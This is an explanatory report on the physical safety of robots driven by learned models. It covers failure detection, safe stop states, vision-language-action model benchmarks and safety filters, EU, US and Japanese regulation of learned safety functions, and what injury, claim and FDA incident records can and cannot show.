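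The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones, which is least likely to hold when the input is unfamiliar. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more robust by training and calibrating them on deliberately altered scenes. Detectors must also be fast enough to use live. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) tested failure detection on six real-world tasks, but had to run the competing methods on recordings because they were too slow.

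An error can pass these checks if the body model makes it consistently and with high confidence. If the model places the spine 5 centimetres too far left in every image, the plans match and the massage finishes normally. Runtime checks are useful as an extra reason to slow down, but the maker shouldn't count on them to keep the tool off the spine.

### When stopping is not safe

All these methods need a safe state, meaning a condition the robot can enter and hold without injuring anyone. For most factory arms, that is standing still with the brakes on.

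Stopping the robot isn't enough when a hand is trapped. Saqib and colleagues point out that a person clamped against a wall may be unable to escape after the robot stops. If the example robot traps a hand with 140 newtons and locks its brakes, most of that force remains. According to the collision model, the hand is compressed by only about 2 millimetres, so a short retreat would release it. The arm should retreat along the path it has just taken, because a new direction might trap something else. The maker also needs to give staff a way to move the arm by hand when the power is off.

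When an instrument is inside a patient, the safe state depends on what the instrument is doing. If the arm freezes, tissue that moves with each breath can pull against it. Withdrawing the instrument automatically could tear whatever its jaws hold, and opening the jaws could restart bleeding if they are clamping an artery. Switching off the cutting current is usually easy, but a person then has to decide whether the jaws should hold or let go, and the robot has to make both possible. Software can't yet make that choice reliably. In the rabbit experiments, it usually misjudged even which phase the operation had reached.

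A walking humanoid has to keep balancing in order to stop. Ding and colleagues define its safe state as a balanced standstill, which the robot also enters if it loses the wireless link to the safety controller. They could use established methods to assess the equipment that sends the stop command, but the robot's own computer has no safety rating, so they could not certify that the robot would carry out the command.

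Sometimes the robot is moving too fast to stop upright. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a learned monitor that predicts whether an emergency stop would still succeed. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026), the robot tries to stop upright if two separate estimates agree that it can. Otherwise it lets itself fall with its joints damped.

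In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. It became less reliable at around 2 to 3 metres per second. The decision rule wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that would have ended in a fall, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If these figures come from the same set of starts, the rule rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked. Each of those rejections would cause an unnecessary fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A damped fall may protect the robot, but it is safe for people only if nobody is within reach.

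### Robots driven by vision-language-action models

Makers of vision-language-action models also rely on protection separate from the model. When Google DeepMind introduced its Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it said they could be connected to lower-level safety controllers specific to each robot. People near a robot then depend on the controllers its builder installs.

A model could also help by recognising danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents tests of whether models can predict the type and severity of an injury, judge whether an action would make it less likely, and identify which objects in a picture a robot must not handle under its written limits. These skills could help a robot refuse a dangerous task, but a correct answer about a picture doesn't show that the robot's arm will move safely.

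Tests of movement are less encouraging. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained eight models on nearly 20,000 collision-free demonstrations and tested them in simulation. In one set of tasks, the robot had to work around a human hand holding an object. The model with the best overall results, π0.5, completed 51 to 59% of these tasks without breaking a safety rule. In the hardest version, with unfamiliar objects and hand positions, it collided in 10% of attempts. A conventional planner that received the exact position of everything had no collisions and completed 87%.

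More training data helped only a little. π0.5 collided in 12.7% of attempts when trained on 50 demonstrations per task instead of 500. Many failures were harmless, because the robot hesitated, ran out of time or picked up the wrong object. Newer models may do better, but a collision rate of 10% would have to fall by several orders of magnitude before a certifier could treat avoidance as a safety function.

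High task success can also hide unsafe contact. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found that models with near-perfect success rates still differed in safety, and suggests that training rewards accurate movement but doesn't penalise excessive force. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) includes limits on contact force in its tests, along with hazards such as blocked views and misleading instructions. However, *SafeVLA-Bench* warns that the simulator can smooth out brief peaks in force, so simulated forces are only a rough guide.

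Adding a safety filter reduces collisions but doesn't eliminate them. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, put a filter based on a barrier function between the π0.5 policy and a robot arm. The filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with virtual shapes and keeps them away from a hazardous object that a camera tracks. In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs in which the hazard was disturbed from 66% to 27%, with little change in task success. On a physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

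Some of the remaining failures come from perception. In 6 of 624 simulated runs, the system misnamed the hazard and protected a different object. The filter also carries out the original command when it can't find a safe one, a design flaw that a certifier would reject. The SARA shield handles this much better by falling back on a braking manoeuvre that it has already checked.

Other filters have similar limits. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that have to infer hazards from images, and collision rates on its two avoidance tasks were still between 46% and 72%. *VLPSA* (2026) protects the robot's whole body but assumes that the arm follows the commanded speeds. Contact can break that assumption, so the method is a poor fit for massage, where the arm is in contact most of the time.

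A vision-language-action model could reasonably control the bench arm if a certified cap limited the arm's speed to 0.15 metres per second wherever it could trap a hand, and a guard kept the tool away from the worker's face. Physical contact tests would still have to confirm the cap. The massage arm is harder to make safe, because the model would also determine where it presses, and a force cap can't distinguish muscle from spine.

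## Meeting the law when a safety function is learned

The example massage robot relies on its learned body model to keep the tool off the spine. Because of this, it may soon need review by an outside assessor in Europe. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Any arm the maker has not supplied by then must meet the new rules, even if identical arms are already in use.

### When a notified body must take part

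Annex I of the European Union's regulation lists the products that may need outside assessment, and the six categories in its Part A always require a notified body. Two of these categories cover separately sold safety components and machines with built-in systems. They apply when the component or system has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensures a safety function. If the system is built in, the notified body assesses only that system, and the maker remains responsible for assessing the rest of the arm.

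Part B covers more conventional products, including devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions. Makers of these products can avoid assessment by a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards, as the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, notes in its draft minutes. No harmonised standard covers learned person detection, so a learned sensor sold on its own would need that assessment under Part B even if it fell outside Part A.

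### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Most models in commercial machines learn before delivery and stay fixed afterwards, so Part A could cover most learned safety functions or almost none, depending on whether the term includes such models.

In an article for Cristal Standards (2025), Pierrick Balaire of the testing company Intertek argues that the law covers frozen models, which have stopped learning. He says the risk comes from behaviour that nobody programmed, which is just as hard to predict after the learning stops. Intertek sells AI assurance, so it would gain from a broad reading, but the argument matches the technical problem, because a frozen network can miss a gloved hand as easily as one that is still learning.

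The wording favours a narrower reading. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) treats the phrase as the regulation's term for self-learning. Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the "intended evolution" of its behaviour after sale. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) describe machines that can learn new actions and become more autonomous. Legislators also adopted the phrase in place of an earlier, broader list that covered every AI system ensuring a safety function.

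But the narrow reading leaves Part A with very little to cover. ISO/IEC's TR 5469 allows a model to keep learning in use only if it can't affect a safety function, and Annex III prohibits changes during learning that could create a hazard. Few makers could therefore justify selling a safety function that keeps learning in use. The regulation also lists uncertainty in existing risk assessment methods as a reason to put a category in Part A, and that uncertainty is at least as great for the frozen models people actually use. The broad reading fits the regulation's purpose better, although the narrow one is closer to its wording, so a maker can't safely assume that either will prevail.

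The Commission's guide to the regulation should help, but the experts drafting it disagree. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) gave the topic of AI safety functions to a subgroup of 41 members. The group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) records a "wide variety of positions", which led the subgroup's leader to write a base text for the others to comment on. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group endorsed chapters on cybersecurity, seating, vibration and overhead power lines on 5 November 2026. The text on AI safety functions still lacked full approval within the editorial group. Even a finished guide would not be legally binding.

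The narrow reading would have an odd result. Suppose a company develops a camera whose frozen model stops a robot when it detects a hand. If the company sells the camera to other robot makers, Part B applies and a notified body has to assess it. If the company builds the same camera into its own robot arm, neither part appears to apply, and the company can assess it without a notified body.

### What the robot must do and record

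Some of the duties in Annex III apply to all machinery, while others depend on the same disputed phrase:

| Duty | Machines it applies to | Meaning for the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perform no action beyond the defined task and movement space | Self-evolving machines designed for some autonomy | The tool stays inside its box above the table, whatever the planner requests |
| Keep data on safety-related decisions for one year | The same machines, where software ensures a safety function | The robot records when it detected a hand and when it slowed down |
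| Assess hazards from foreseeable later learning | Machines intended to evolve after sale | The maker assesses what the body model might learn from customers |
| Keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload | All machines | The robot records every update to the force cap |
| Identify the software needed for safe operation | All machines | Staff can read the installed version at any time |

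It is unclear how much data the one-year record must contain. At 30 images a second and 2,000 hours a year, the body model makes 216 million detections. A 100-byte entry for each would take about 22 gigabytes, which is easy to store, but adding a one-megabyte depth image to each entry would take 216 terabytes. Without the images, an investigator could tell that the model detected no hand, but not what it had mistaken the hand for.

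Makers keep these records only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the clause gives an injured customer no right to see them. If the customer complains after 14 months, the log will still show which software the robot was running, but the record of the robot's decisions may be gone.

The regulation also requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. If failing to detect a hand counts as such an error, no learned model can meet this requirement by itself. Under Annex III, if the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet an objective, the maker must come as close to it as possible, for example by adding a separate force cap.

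Section 1.3.7 requires makers to prevent contact that could lead to accidents, which leaves room for harmless contact. Makers must adapt this prevention, and their measures against psychological stress, both for people working alongside machines and for people interacting with them directly. Section 1.4.3, however, requires protective devices to keep people from reaching moving parts. A light curtain can do that, but the rule makes no sense for a massage robot, which has to touch the person. A maker who relies on force limiting should therefore explain in the technical file how the design satisfies both sections.

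Where relevant, self-evolving machines must also announce to operators what they are about to do. A customer lying face down would benefit most from hearing that the tool is moving to the left shoulder, but the regulation defines operators as the people who install, run, clean or repair the machine, so a customer who only lies on the table may not qualify. Under the Council's recitals, makers should allow for consumers' lack of experience even when a business uses the machine to serve them, which partly fills this gap.

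### How machinery left the AI Act's direct regime

The AI Act classes AI in a regulated product as high-risk if the AI is either a safety component or the product itself, and the product requires third-party conformity assessment. High-risk AI is subject to duties on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among others. Until this summer, a robot maker with a high-risk model would have had to satisfy both these duties and the Machinery Regulation.

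*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, ended that overlap. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, so the high-risk duties no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reproduces a bridging rule under which makers who follow the AI Act's harmonised standards are presumed to meet the new requirements until standards for AI in machinery exist.

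The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for convenience, automation or performance no longer counts if it has nothing to do with safety. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever the maker intended it for.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) illustrate both tests. A vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. A system that aims a crop sprayer may also be one, because it could endanger people nearby if it fails to account for them. A massage planner is similar to the sprayer system, since its purpose is to follow the muscles but an error can put the tool on the spine.

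The second condition depends on what "self-evolving" means. Under the draft, machinery in both parts of Annex I counts as requiring third-party assessment, even where the maker may declare conformity alone. But if frozen models fall outside Part A, a vision system built into a robot meets the first condition and fails the second. The Commission's own example of a safety component would then not be high-risk, and the requirements due in 2028 would not apply to it. The guidelines can't settle this because, as the European Commission (2026) acknowledges, they are not binding and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

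### Medical robots stay under the AI Act

The July amendment left medical devices in Section A. If a medical robot needs assessment by a notified body and its AI is a safety component, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. These duties would probably apply to the clinic version of the example robot.

The notified body that reviews the robot under the Medical Device Regulation can check the AI requirements in the same procedure, if it has shown it is competent to. The Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because a product law already offers equal protection.

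A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a robot model before the cut-off date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives makers a reason not to retrain an old body model, even when retraining would make it safer.

A pending revision of the medical device rules, proposed by the Commission in December 2025, would move them to Section B as well. Medical robots would then get their AI requirements through their own product law, as machinery does. Both routes are likely to require evidence on data, testing and oversight, so a maker planning a 2028 launch should prepare it either way.

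### Whether the simpler regime protects people

Industry argues for the change on the grounds that two laws would have covered the same camera, with two sets of documents and possibly conflicting interpretations. About 98% of firms in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Council's recitals, and few of them have a department for AI law. The standards that were supposed to explain the AI Act's duties were also late. The engineering argument is that one assessor should examine the model and the arm together, because the danger of failing to detect a hand depends on the arm's speed and force.

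The main drawback is delay. Annex III sets no quality requirements for training data, so between January 2027 and August 2028 a maker could meet its specific AI provisions without showing that the model had been trained on enough examples of gloved hands or dark skin. The general duty to reduce risk still applies, but it is much less specific, so an inspector would have less to cite. Mahler also observes that the Machinery Regulation covers only health and safety, whereas the AI Act also covers human rights. That difference matters for a massage robot that films undressed customers, though data protection law covers part of it.

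Another complaint is about the origin of the AI provisions, which an article in Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical reference work, traces to fewer than half a dozen of the member states on the expert group. That may help explain the vague wording, but it is a weak objection to a law that Parliament and the Council both adopted. The move to a single regime is sensible if the delegated acts are as demanding as the duties they replace. The amendment requires a consistent level of protection, but nobody can check whether the acts provide it until the Commission publishes them.

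### The United States and Japan

No general American law requires a robot maker to have an outside body examine a learned safety function. In the workplace, the employer is responsible for safety, and OSHA can cite it under its general rules. The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body, published the American adoption of the new ISO 10218 in 2025 as ANSI/A3 R15.06. This voluntary standard sets the same reliability levels as the ISO text, whether or not the safety function is learned. An American integrator who follows it therefore faces the same technical problem as a European one but doesn't need a notified body's approval.

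For products sold to households, the Consumer Product Safety Act works mostly after the sale. A maker who learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, and the commission can order a recall. The act excludes medical devices, which may leave a gap in the oversight of home massage arms. Under its wellness policy, the FDA could choose not to regulate an arm that still counts as a device, and the maker could then argue that the commission has no authority over it.

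Japan also regulates mainly through the employer. Its Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires a fence or similar barrier where an industrial robot could endanger workers, but exempts robots whose motors are all rated at 80 watts or less. The example robot is almost certainly too powerful for that exemption. In December 2013, the labour ministry clarified that an employer may omit the fence if a risk assessment shows that the danger has been removed, or if the maker and installer have followed ISO 10218 and documented that they did.

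This gives the ISO standard more legal weight in Japan than it has in the United States, but neither country's workplace rules have provisions specific to machine learning, and they don't protect spa customers. Japan's consumer product law requires makers and importers to report serious accidents within ten days, but it covers products meant mainly for ordinary consumers, so it may not apply to a professional massage arm.

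### The example robot under two designs

In the first design, the learned model only steers, and a conventional safety controller caps speed, force and workspace. In the second, the model also decides when the arm must stop. The European rules treat them differently:

| Question | Model only steers | Model also decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model ensure a safety function? | No, if other measures prevent the injuries | Yes |
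| Must a notified body assess the model? | No | Yes on the broad reading; on the narrow reading, only if the maker sells the system separately |
| Is the model high-risk under the AI Act? | No, because the arm needs no third-party assessment | Yes, if the system needs third-party assessment |
| Must the robot keep safety decisions for a year? | Those of the cap, on the broad reading | Those of the model as well, on the broad reading |

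The first design is realistic at the bench because the cap and a guard for the worker's face can prevent injury when the model is wrong. The maker can then assess the robot without a notified body.

If the maker of a massage robot relies on the body model in its risk assessment to keep the tool off the spine, the model is carrying out a protective measure, and its failure increases the risk. That meets the regulation's definition of a safety function, so it would be misleading to say that the model only steers the tool. The maker could avoid this classification by fitting a tool too soft to injure a spine, but not by leaving the spine out of the risk assessment.

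A maker who chooses the second design should plan for a notified body, even though the narrow reading might spare it the expense. If an authority later adopts the broad reading, the robots will lack a required assessment and the authority can order them off the market. The maker should approach the notified body early, because there is no agreed method for assessing the model at the level the protective stop needs. Using a certified scanner to make the stopping decision at the bench may cost less than getting the model accepted.

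The owner who moves the arm from the bench to the massage table may also take on the maker's duties. Under the regulation, a change the maker did not plan is a "substantial modification" if it both creates a new hazard or increases a risk and requires new protective devices that alter the safety control system. Whoever makes the change must then carry out a new conformity assessment of the affected parts. If the original maker never intended the arm for massage, fitting the new head and its force cap would probably be a substantial modification, and the spa owner would have to sign the declaration of conformity.

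## Reading the incident records

A maker signs the declaration of conformity before the robot has touched many people. Evidence of how robots behave afterwards comes mostly from injury reports, insurance claims, recalls and lawsuits. A certifier can use these records to find hazards that a risk assessment missed. They are much less useful for estimating how often robots hurt people, and they seldom show whether a robot's perception was at fault.

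### Deaths and severe injuries at work

US codes for the sources of workplace injuries did not separate robots from other machines. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) therefore searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", and found 41 deaths. The true number is probably higher, because the search would miss a robot described only as a machine.

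How these people died matters more to a certifier than how many died. In 34 cases the robot was fixed in place, and in at least 32 it hit the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. Seventeen of those records describe the work, and in 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In an earlier case that Layne cites, a worker was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed him.

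The example robot needs more of this attention than an ordinary arm because someone has to wipe its depth cameras. Contact tests of normal operation don't cover a worker leaning over the bench with a cloth. The integrator must require staff to cut and lock off the power before cleaning, and must ensure that the arm can't restart by itself when the cameras' view clears.

Employers must also tell OSHA about any work injury that leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a stay in hospital. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022:

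| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Main injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, and fractures to the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures to the legs and feet |

Amputations are so common in the records partly because losing a fingertip must always be reported, while a broken finger must be reported only if the worker is admitted to hospital. Even so, the pattern supports the study's call for guards and for collision avoidance that detects individual hands and feet. A sensor that detects only whole people would not protect a worker whose fingers are under the example robot's tool.

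These reports can't show whether ISO's contact limits are right. A robot that stays within the limits might bruise someone but should not put them in hospital, so any injury it caused would probably never be reported to OSHA.

### What Ohio counted as collaborative

Workers' compensation claims also include minor injuries. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the records of the state's insurance fund by keyword and had three reviewers read each of the 2,399 results. They classified 1,076 claims as robot-related. About 85% of these involved only medical care or at most seven days off work.

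| Cause | Claims |
|---|---|
| An object or equipment struck the worker | 301 |
| Overexertion involving an outside source, such as lifting | 180 |
| The worker struck an object or equipment | 165 |
| Equipment or objects caught or compressed the worker | 144 |
| Fall, slip or trip | 114 |
| Everything else | 172 |

Many of these injuries have little to do with a robot's force or speed. Overexertion includes back strain from loading parts into a robot's workstation, and in 202 claims the robot had no power. Falls made up about a tenth of the claims but 30% of the cost, and an integrator who looked only at contact forces would miss trip hazards such as a cable on the floor.

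Suresh and colleagues report that 75.7% of the claims involved "collaborative applications". In ISO's terms, that would mean people and the moving robot could share space. However, they describe the category as covering tasks such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding, all of which robots also do behind fences. Welders filed more of the claims than workers in any other occupation.

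The reviewers had to make this judgement from descriptions of one to three sentences. They classed 815 claims as collaborative but could establish that the robot was uncaged in only 336, so at least 479 of the collaborative claims, or 59%, involved a robot that was caged or whose caging was unknown. The claims also go back to 2001, fifteen years before ISO published its contact limits. The 75.7% is best read as the share of claims in which someone was working with or near a robot on a common factory task, not as evidence that force-limited robots cause three quarters of robot injuries.

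The number of claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have contributed. That is plausible, particularly because robot use was growing. But they couldn't calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts. The data also exclude most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Claims could also have fallen because workers moved to employers outside the fund or became less willing to file.

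Temporary workers are easy to overlook in these data. Of the 158 claims in the service sector, 98 came from agency staff working in manufacturing. These workers may not know the site or the robot, so the integrator of the example arm can't assume that everyone at the bench has had the training described in the handbook.

### Surgical robots in the FDA's database

The FDA collects adverse event reports on medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals have narrower reporting duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. A report shows that somebody linked a device to an event, but doesn't prove that the device caused it.

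The largest recent analysis, Hsieh and Huang's *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (2025), found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, or about one for every 240 of the estimated 15.9 million operations in that period. For every 100,000 operations, there were 55.2 reported injuries and 3.1 reported deaths. Surgeons switched to another technique in 21.8 of every 100,000 operations and abandoned 2.1.

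Broken or faulty instruments account for many of the malfunctions. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a 2016 study by Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013. A later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, gives the most common specific problems:

| Problem | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces falling into the patient | 14.7% |
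| Electrical arcing | 10.5% |
| Unintended movement or activation of an instrument | 8.6% |
| System or software errors | 5.0% |
| Video or imaging problems | 2.6% |

Studies of single procedures also found that hardware accounted for most reported problems. Pierce, Roberts and colleagues (2021) attributed 76.4% of malfunctions in robotic prostate removal to instruments. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) classed 304 of 546 reported events in robotic hip replacement as hardware failures during surgery.

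Hardware may be the main weakness, but hardware faults are also the easiest to report. A nurse can see a broken blade and send it back to the maker. If a robot cuts bone 2 millimetres from the planned line because its tracking was off, nothing is broken, and the surgeon may blame the plan, the patient's anatomy or their own hands.

The da Vinci data are also of little use for assessing learned perception, because the surgeon watches the video and decides where to cut. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* gives an example in which a surgeon misidentified the anatomy and severed an artery, and the patient died. The same mistake by a learned model would probably enter the database under the same label, "death".

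Comparisons between robot models need caution too. Hsieh and Huang found that the da Vinci SP had 29.9 times the reported injury rate of the more established X and Xi models, but only 6.2 times the reported death rate. If the SP were thirty times as dangerous, its reported death rate would probably be higher. Some of the gap may come from hospitals reporting minor injuries more readily with the SP, or from surgeons using it for different operations. The difference is large enough to justify a proper study, which Hsieh and Huang recommend.

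Adverse event reports are most useful when several describe the same unusual failure. Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci, recalled one type of stapler cartridge in 2026 after five reports of bleeding, including one death, according to MedTech Dive. In each pattern of failure the company described, the system indicated that the stapler had fired completely, but the line of staples had gaps. Five reports can't give a failure rate, but they were enough to identify a specific fault and withdraw the part.

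### TruDi and recalls of AI devices

The best-known recent case of suspected perception failure in surgery involves TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. TruDi isn't a robot, since it moves nothing itself. Its maker announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning, partly to identify anatomy and calculate a path between two points.

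Reuters published an investigation of the system in February 2026, which also appeared in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100. The reports up to November 2025 describe injuries to at least 10 people, most allegedly after TruDi gave the surgeon wrong information about where an instrument was. One patient leaked fluid from around the brain, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull.

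Two patients who had strokes are suing. One alleges that TruDi misled the surgeon during an operation in June 2022, and that an injury to the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, led to a clot. The other alleges that the developers aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the claims in either suit. The same surgeon performed both operations, so they are not independent tests of the software.

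Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the product or its AI and any injury. It argues that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

Chance can't explain a rise from eight reports to at least 100, but greater use of TruDi could. The yearly number of reports rose about ninefold, so if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation would not have changed. Other software changes, several reports about one incident and greater awareness of the problem could also have contributed. Still, the consistent complaint about wrong positions is a good reason to investigate. The maker could help settle the question by publishing the number of operations with each software version and comparing displayed positions with scans.

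Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices that the FDA lists as using AI. Only 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. A malfunction in an AI device may be unrelated to the AI, such as a broken cable.

Recalls are somewhat stronger evidence, because a company or regulator has decided that something needs correcting. Tuoi Tre News reports that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls in a study published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. In 43% of the recalls, the problem surfaced less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that testing before sale misses faults that users find quickly. The figures don't show that the learned models caused these faults, and they cover AI devices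 in general, not just those that guide surgery.

### The allegations against Figure AI

Humanoid robots have a much shorter record than surgical ones, and one of the most detailed public accounts of their dangers comes from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He says it fired him for warning executives that its robots were dangerous.

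The complaint describes impact tests on the Figure 02 robot. *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* (Landymore) reports Gruendel's allegation that the impacts measured twenty times the threshold of pain, and his estimate that the robot could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Comparing these figures with ISO's limits requires knowing the speed, the contact area and the part of the body the test imitated.

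Gruendel also alleges that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. He alleges that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because of how it looked. The law firm DDG writes in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that the complaint also accuses Figure of having no formal system for tracking incidents and near misses.

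Figure calls the allegations "falsehoods" and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. According to the complaint, the company had told Gruendel the reason was a change in direction. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public report of a ruling or settlement. The suit is about retaliation, so the court could decide it without establishing how hard the robot hits.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its AI incident monitor as *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), with a summary written by AI. The entry makes the case easier to find but adds no evidence. A researcher who counted the lawsuit, the news articles and the database entry separately would record one disputed near miss as several incidents.

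### Why the counts don't give rates

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by some measure of use, such as operations, hours or contacts, but most records contain only the incidents. Rowe and Rowe (2026), in *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, found 46 reports on the ROSA joint-replacement robot and 45 on its competitor MAKO. If surgeons had used one robot five times as often as the other, its reporting rate would be about a fifth as high.

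The right measure also depends on the question. Suppose the example robot works at the bench for 2,000 hours a year and injures one hand. If a hand is within its reach for only 100 of those hours, the rate is one injury per 100 hours of exposure, twenty times the rate per operating hour. A bench where people reached in less often would look safer per operating hour, even if the robot were just as dangerous to anyone who did.

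Even with a good measure of use, many incidents never enter the record. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, summarises a study of the da Vinci maker's own data on about 1.8 million operations in 2022. Surgical teams abandoned 0.07% of them and switched technique in 0.05%. Those figures allow a rough comparison with the FDA reports:

| Event | FDA reports, per 100,000 operations | Maker's data, per 100,000 operations | FDA figure as a share of the maker's |
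|---|---|---|---|
| Operation abandoned | 2.1 | 70 | 3% |
| Switch to another technique | 21.8 | 50 | 44% |

The two sources cover different years and may define the events differently. For example, the maker may count an operation that the team called off before the first cut, even though such an event might not need a report. But if the comparison is even roughly right, under-reporting varies so much between types of event that no single correction factor would work.

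Publicity can instead inflate the number of reports. Suppose users report 5% of the problems with a device until a newspaper covers it, and 20% afterwards. Reports would quadruple with no change in the device. Lawyers looking for clients and warnings from regulators can have a similar effect. An analyst should therefore compare the dates of the incidents, not just the dates of the reports, and check whether serious injuries rose along with minor complaints.

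Some reports also turn out to be wrong. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event, and attributed some of the others to problems displaying data. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also had data that the people who filed the reports may have lacked.

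For spa robots, the records may not exist, because workplace reporting doesn't cover customers and the maker of a wellness product may have no duty to report to the FDA. A bruised customer might complain to the spa and accept a refund, leaving no public record. A lack of reports about massage or lash robots would therefore be very weak evidence that they are safe.

### What a useful report would contain

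A perception failure is hard to find in any of these records because the standard forms have no field for it. The FDA labels each event as death, injury, malfunction, other or not provided. If the example robot pressed on a customer's spine because its body model was 5 centimetres off, the spa might file the event as an injury. An engineer would then test the arm, find every part working and the force within its limit, and might conclude that the robot had not malfunctioned.

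A better form would record what the robot perceived, what it was told to do and what it did. The table below lists the fields that would be most useful and applies them to the refrigerator incident as Landymore and DDG describe it.

| Field | Why an investigator needs it | What the public accounts of the Figure incident give |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, tool, and versions of software and learned model | To find other robots with the same fault | A Figure robot; no software version |
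| Hours of use, and hours with people in reach | To calculate a rate | Nothing |
| Task and mode, such as normal work, testing or maintenance | To identify which protections should have been active | Nothing |
| Position and role of each person nearby | To judge what could have happened | An employee, narrowly missed |
| Sensor output and true positions just before the event | To detect a perception failure | Nothing |
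| Commanded movement and actual movement | To separate a planning error from a control fault | Nothing |
| Protective functions that acted or failed to act | To check the safety controller and its settings | Nothing |
| Force, speed, contact area and body part | To compare the contact with the limits | No contact with a person; a gash in a steel door |
| Cause, marked as confirmed, suspected or unknown | To keep allegations apart from findings | An alleged malfunction |

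Most of the answers are missing, and without them an investigator cannot tell what needs fixing. If the robot's model placed the refrigerator half a metre too far away, the arm may have hit the door while following an otherwise reasonable plan. If the model had the position right and the arm moved without a command, the fault was in the controls, and better vision would not have helped. In either case, the investigator would also want to know why no speed limit prevented the blow.

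The form would work better for the massage robot, whose maker could fill in most of it from logs. An entry might give a commanded force of 60 newtons, a measured force of 61, and the robot's estimate of the spine's position, 5 centimetres to the left of where a therapist later found it. The position error is evidence of a perception failure that could not be detected from the force readings alone. Someone would have to check the customer's back soon after the injury to measure that error, because the logs don't contain the spine's true position.

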